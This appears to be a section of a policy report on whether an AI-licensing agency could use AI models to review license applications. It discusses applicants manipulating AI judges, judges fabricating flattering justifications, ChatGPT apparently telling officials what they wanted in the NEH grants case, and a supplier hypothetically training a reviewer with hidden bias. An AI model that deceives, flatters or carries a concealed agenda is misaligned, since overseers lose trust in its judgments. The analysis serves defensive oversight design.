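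But the hardware and weights permits are the easier parts of the review, and on the earlier estimate they account for only 200 of the 1,600 review hours for each model. Software that did all the work on both would replace about 7 or 8 of the 60 reviewers. The training and deployment permits depend on what a model might be able to do and whether its safeguards are good enough, and nobody yet has a standard format for evidence about either.

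## Could applicants deceive an AI reviewer, and would its decisions stand in court?

Applicants could probably raise their scores a little by writing in the style an AI reviewer prefers, and a determined developer might raise them further. The agency's best defense would be to have the software read records, such as training logs and cloud bills, instead of descriptions. A refusal made with AI's help could stand in court if an official with the legal power to decide had read the evidence and could explain the result. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled against the government over more than 1,400 canceled grants. Officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel and had never read the applications.

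### Applications written to please the software

Hiring is the closest parallel, because job applicants now write with AI and employers screen with it. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven AI models write cover letters for 500 candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. Every model wrote for the same candidates, so differences in the average scores their letters received came from the writing.

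When evaluators saw only the letter, the most favored writer scored 0.45 points above average and the least favored 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Strong candidates outscored middling ones by 2.25 points on their CVs alone, so the best writing tool's advantage was about a fifth of that gap without the CV and about a twentieth with it. Even then, with the worst combination of tools, about two in 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones.

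These figures probably understate the risk for licensing, because nobody in the study was trying to fool the evaluators. A developer that filed 16 applications a year could compare its filings with the agency's responses and learn what works. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) cites research showing that people can covertly manipulate AI scoring. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews work showing that AI judges sometimes prefer an eloquent answer to a more accurate one, then justify the choice by praising the style. A polished safety plan could therefore outscore a plainer one with better precautions.

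Stronger models are harder to sway, but they can still be swayed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges changed their verdict when they saw the same two answers in the opposite order. One small model did so 32 percent of the time, and several much stronger ones did so 12 to 15 percent of the time. The study covered only eight judges and one dataset. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias and found strong judges still susceptible to several, though the strong models it names date from 2025.

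The agency would have to test models on its own forms rather than buy whichever one a study had found fairest, because a model's sensitivity to who wrote an application can change with the documents it sees. In the hiring experiment, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most sensitive to the choice of writer when it saw only letters, and the least sensitive when it also saw CVs. One DeepSeek model became much more sensitive once it had the CV. The agency could, for instance, have several models reword the same application and check that the score didn't change.

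### Logs, surprise checks and several models

A developer can improve its prose without lying, but it has to falsify a training log to make the log look better. The cloud provider's bill may then contradict the log, and the developer risks the penalties for a false report. This is a stronger reason to prefer logs than the hiring results are, since applicants also write their own CVs.

Unannounced checks help because the applicant can't prepare answers in advance. With a day's notice, the agency might ask for the records of one stretch of training or for a saved copy of the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that under federal paperwork law, the White House budget office must approve identical questions that an agency puts to ten or more people or companies, which can take more than half a year. A new questionnaire for all 15 developers would need that approval. But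 the law exempts direct observation by officials and samples of products, so inspections and tests of a model probably would not need it.

Using several models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that, for this reason, a majority vote of models was not reliably better than a single model. The table applies the paper's formula for correlated errors to the screen in the running example, which catches 90 percent of defective applications and flags 20 percent of sound ones. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, halfway between independent errors and identical ones.

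| Screen | Defective applications missed a year | Sound applications flagged a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.2 | 46 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.3 | 24 |
| Majority of three, correlation of 0.5 | 1.1 | 42 |
| Any one of three, correlation of 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |

If the errors of three models are correlated, their majority vote is hardly better than one model. Sending an application to a person when at least one of the three models flags it would cut the misses by more than half. If reviewers examined only flagged applications, the extra false alarms would raise the number of reviewers needed from about 8 to about 12.

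The assumption of correlated errors is realistic. Pagan and colleagues found that evaluators from different companies often rewarded the same features of style and agreed well above chance on which model had written the best letter. Models would probably share fewer errors if they read different evidence, for example if one read the safety plan, another the logs and a third the outside bills.

### A reviewer built by an applicant

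Industry and universities have most of the expertise in machine learning (Smith 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*), so the agency would probably depend on software from a company that also applies for licenses.

The software might favor its maker without anyone intending it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models used as evaluators favored résumés they had written themselves. Pagan and colleagues put the rate in that study at 67 to 82 percent of comparisons with human-written equivalents. The effect in their own experiment was smaller and varied by model. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 of a point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no extra credit. A label naming the supposed author can also change an evaluator's preference, whoever wrote the text, so the agency should remove such labels and the developer's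 name before scoring.

Deliberate bias would be harder to find. A supplier could train its model to go easy on its own applications or to be harsh on its rivals'. There is no evidence that any supplier has done this, and a company that was caught could lose its license. But AI agents usually failed to find the hidden goal in Anthropic's auditing experiment, so the agency could not be sure of noticing such bias. Barring a supplier's model from reviewing the supplier's own applications would cover only 16 of the 240 applications a year. The model could still review the other 224, which would come from the supplier's competitors.

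Confidentiality is the more immediate problem. An application would describe a developer's compute budget, training plans and security weaknesses. Freedom of information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, and Mark and Scher advise the agency to say so on its forms. But this would not stop an AI supplier from seeing a rival's application processed on its servers. The agency would need to run the software on government machines that send nothing back to the supplier.

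Depending on one supplier would also make it harder for the agency to enforce its rules against that company. If the agency suspended the company's license, it could lose its own review software during the dispute.

An open-weight model would solve several of these problems. The agency could run it privately and keep the same version for years, so it could rerun an old decision for a court. Its staff could also examine the model's internal activity, which *Inside the Unfair Judge* uses to try to detect bias in AI judges. But applicants could download the same model and practice deceiving it. The agency could make that practice less useful by privately training its copy further. Also, some of the companies that release strong open-weight models are Chinese, and another, Meta, would be an applicant.

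A model that the government trained itself would have no outside supplier, but it would be expensive. A training run at the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing would cost more than three years of reviewing applications without AI, estimated at $31 million a year for 240 applications.

The most practical arrangement is probably to run models from two rival companies and one open-weight model, all on government machines, and send an application to a person if any model flags it. If one company's model were lenient toward its maker, the other two could still flag the application. If it were harsh toward a rival, the application would go to an official to clear up the false alarm rather than being refused. The agency should also be able to change suppliers. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators approve automated compliance software only when several vendors offer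 it, mainly to keep prices down, and the same rule would protect the agency as a buyer.

### Officials who trust the software too much

All of this relies on officials checking the software's work, and experiments suggest that people often don't. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from about 82 percent to about 45 percent.

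License reviewers might do better because they would have weeks with each application, but a new agency would have few experienced reviewers. If the AI wrongly described 1.2 defective applications a year as sound, reviewers who caught 80 percent of such errors would find about one a year, and reviewers who caught 20 percent would find one about every four years. At the lower rate, having a person read every application would add little protection.

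Some designs reduce the problem. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that making people decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency's reviewers might push to remove them.

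A licensing agency could require reviewers to record a provisional view of the main evidence before they see the AI's scores. If this took 40 hours per application, the agency would need 39 reviewers for 240 applications, instead of the 33 estimated with AI.

The agency would also have to measure whether its reviewers were checking the software's advice. The rate at which they agree with it is a poor measure, because reviewers also agree with good advice. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, chairs accepted their expert council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted its peer review. A better test would be to plant errors in the notes reviewers receive. If the agency planted two a year for each of 33 reviewers, it could use the 66 results to estimate the detection rate to within about 12 percentage points. Supervisors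 would correct the notes before any decision.

### The humanities grants case

The NEH canceled the 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million, in April 2025, after two officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had looked for grants to end. One of them gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had not already marked, and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He did not define the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes.

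In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge in New York ruled that the grant cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants (McMahon, 2026). The cancellation notices carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had tried to save some of the grants, but the DOGE officials rejected his recommendation. A signature from someone in his position would not count as human review.

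The government argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had chosen which grants to cut. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. An agency that relied on AI to refuse a license could not expect to blame the software either.

McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answer the officials wanted and supplied reasons to fit. Officials could therefore misuse an AI reviewer as easily as applicants could. An agency under pressure to refuse a company could ask the software for grounds and would probably get some. Keeping a word-for-word record of every question officials ask the software would make this easier to catch.

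The case is a limited guide to licensing. The plaintiffs' complaint, *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026), also alleged that the cancellations were arbitrary and lacked reasoned explanations, but McMahon decided the case on the other three grounds. Her ruling therefore does not settle how much AI assistance an agency can use in an otherwise lawful decision, and it does not bind other courts.

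### What a refused applicant could argue

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which Mark and Scher apply to AI licensing, describes four ways an agency can fail this test, and an AI reviewer could cause any of them.

| Reason to set aside a refusal | How an AI reviewer could cause it | Evidence that would answer it |
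|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor Congress did not intend | The score depends on writing style | Tests showing that rewording barely changes scores |
| It ignored an important part of the problem | The software skipped a file | A list of the files, with the official who read each |
| Its explanation contradicts the evidence | The summary misstates a test result | Quotations that an official checked against the originals |
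| Its explanation is too implausible to be expert judgment | The stated reason doesn't fit the application | The official's own written reasons |

Judges often can't tell whether a technical decision was right, but Caputo points out that they can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons. He thinks techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning might eventually offer a better guarantee than courts get from human officials. AI judges tend to invent flattering reasons for their choices, which suggests this is some way off. For now, an official should write the reasons, and the software's explanation should go into the file as evidence.

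Courts usually defer most to an agency's scientific predictions, which would help the agency defend a forecast of what a model could do. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reading of its own statute. A developer could therefore challenge the agency's interpretation of "catastrophic risk" and have a judge interpret the term independently.

The developer could also find out what role the software played. Courts normally review the file the agency compiled, but *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), an earlier ruling in the grants litigation, recounts how the court found the NEH's file incomplete, ordered thorough searches and made four officials available for questioning under oath. A licensing agency should expect a court to see its prompts, the version of the model it used and any results it discarded.

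A refused developer might also make a due process argument. The government generally has to give notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before it takes away something a person is legally entitled to, and the developer might say that software built by its competitor is not impartial. The argument would be strongest if the software had decided the case, and much weaker if an official had reached the same conclusion from the evidence. An existing license is also better protected than a first application. Mark and Scher expect that courts might require a hearing before the agency ends a license, except when the danger to the public is imminent. An AI alert could justify an immediate inspection, but would rarely be enough to revoke a license.

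They also think licensing itself would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if the standards were clear, decisions were prompt, courts could review them and the government had to justify each refusal. That last condition would bar the government from refusing a license because of a low score from the software that nobody could explain.

A successful challenge to a denial would usually send the application back to the agency for a new decision, not produce a license. Lawsuits would not correct wrongful approvals, because a developer that wins approval through an inflated score has no reason to sue. The agency would have to find those errors itself by having reviewers redo a random sample of approvals without the software.

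### Federal rules on high-impact AI

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget sets extra rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They must also make sure a human can intervene and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

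These rules would clearly cover software that approved licenses automatically, but they might not cover software that only set the order in which officials read applications. The memorandum instructs agencies and probably gives a refused applicant no right to sue. A developer could still cite a missing test as evidence that the agency had been careless.

### Conditions for relying on AI

AI assistance could withstand all four problems if the agency used it to find information in records and left judgment to officials. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* suggests testing each task by whether accountable officials can meaningfully check the result. Comparing a declared FLOP total with the logs passes this test because a reviewer can repeat the sum. An AI's score for the overall quality of a safety plan would pass only if the reviewer also scored the plan.

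Legal requirements for openness limit how much of the review an agency can hide from applicants. Licensing criteria have to be public, refused applicants must get reasons, and a lawsuit can expose the AI reviewer's instructions. The agency therefore should not depend on secret instructions, and should design a review that still works after a developer has read them. It can then publish the criteria and keep secret only the timing of inspections and which records it will request.

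Several rules would have to be in place from the first application:

- Officials record their own view before they see the AI's scores, and the official who signs can overrule both the software and anyone who pressed for a result.
- The software runs on government machines, and any model's flag sends the application to a person.
- The agency keeps every prompt, output and model version.
- No application for a frontier model is approved or refused by software alone.

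These rules would reduce the number of reviewers that AI saves. The earlier estimate of 42 reviewers includes the people needed to recheck the software's routine work. The provisional views would raise it to 48, which is still 12 fewer than the agency would need without AI.
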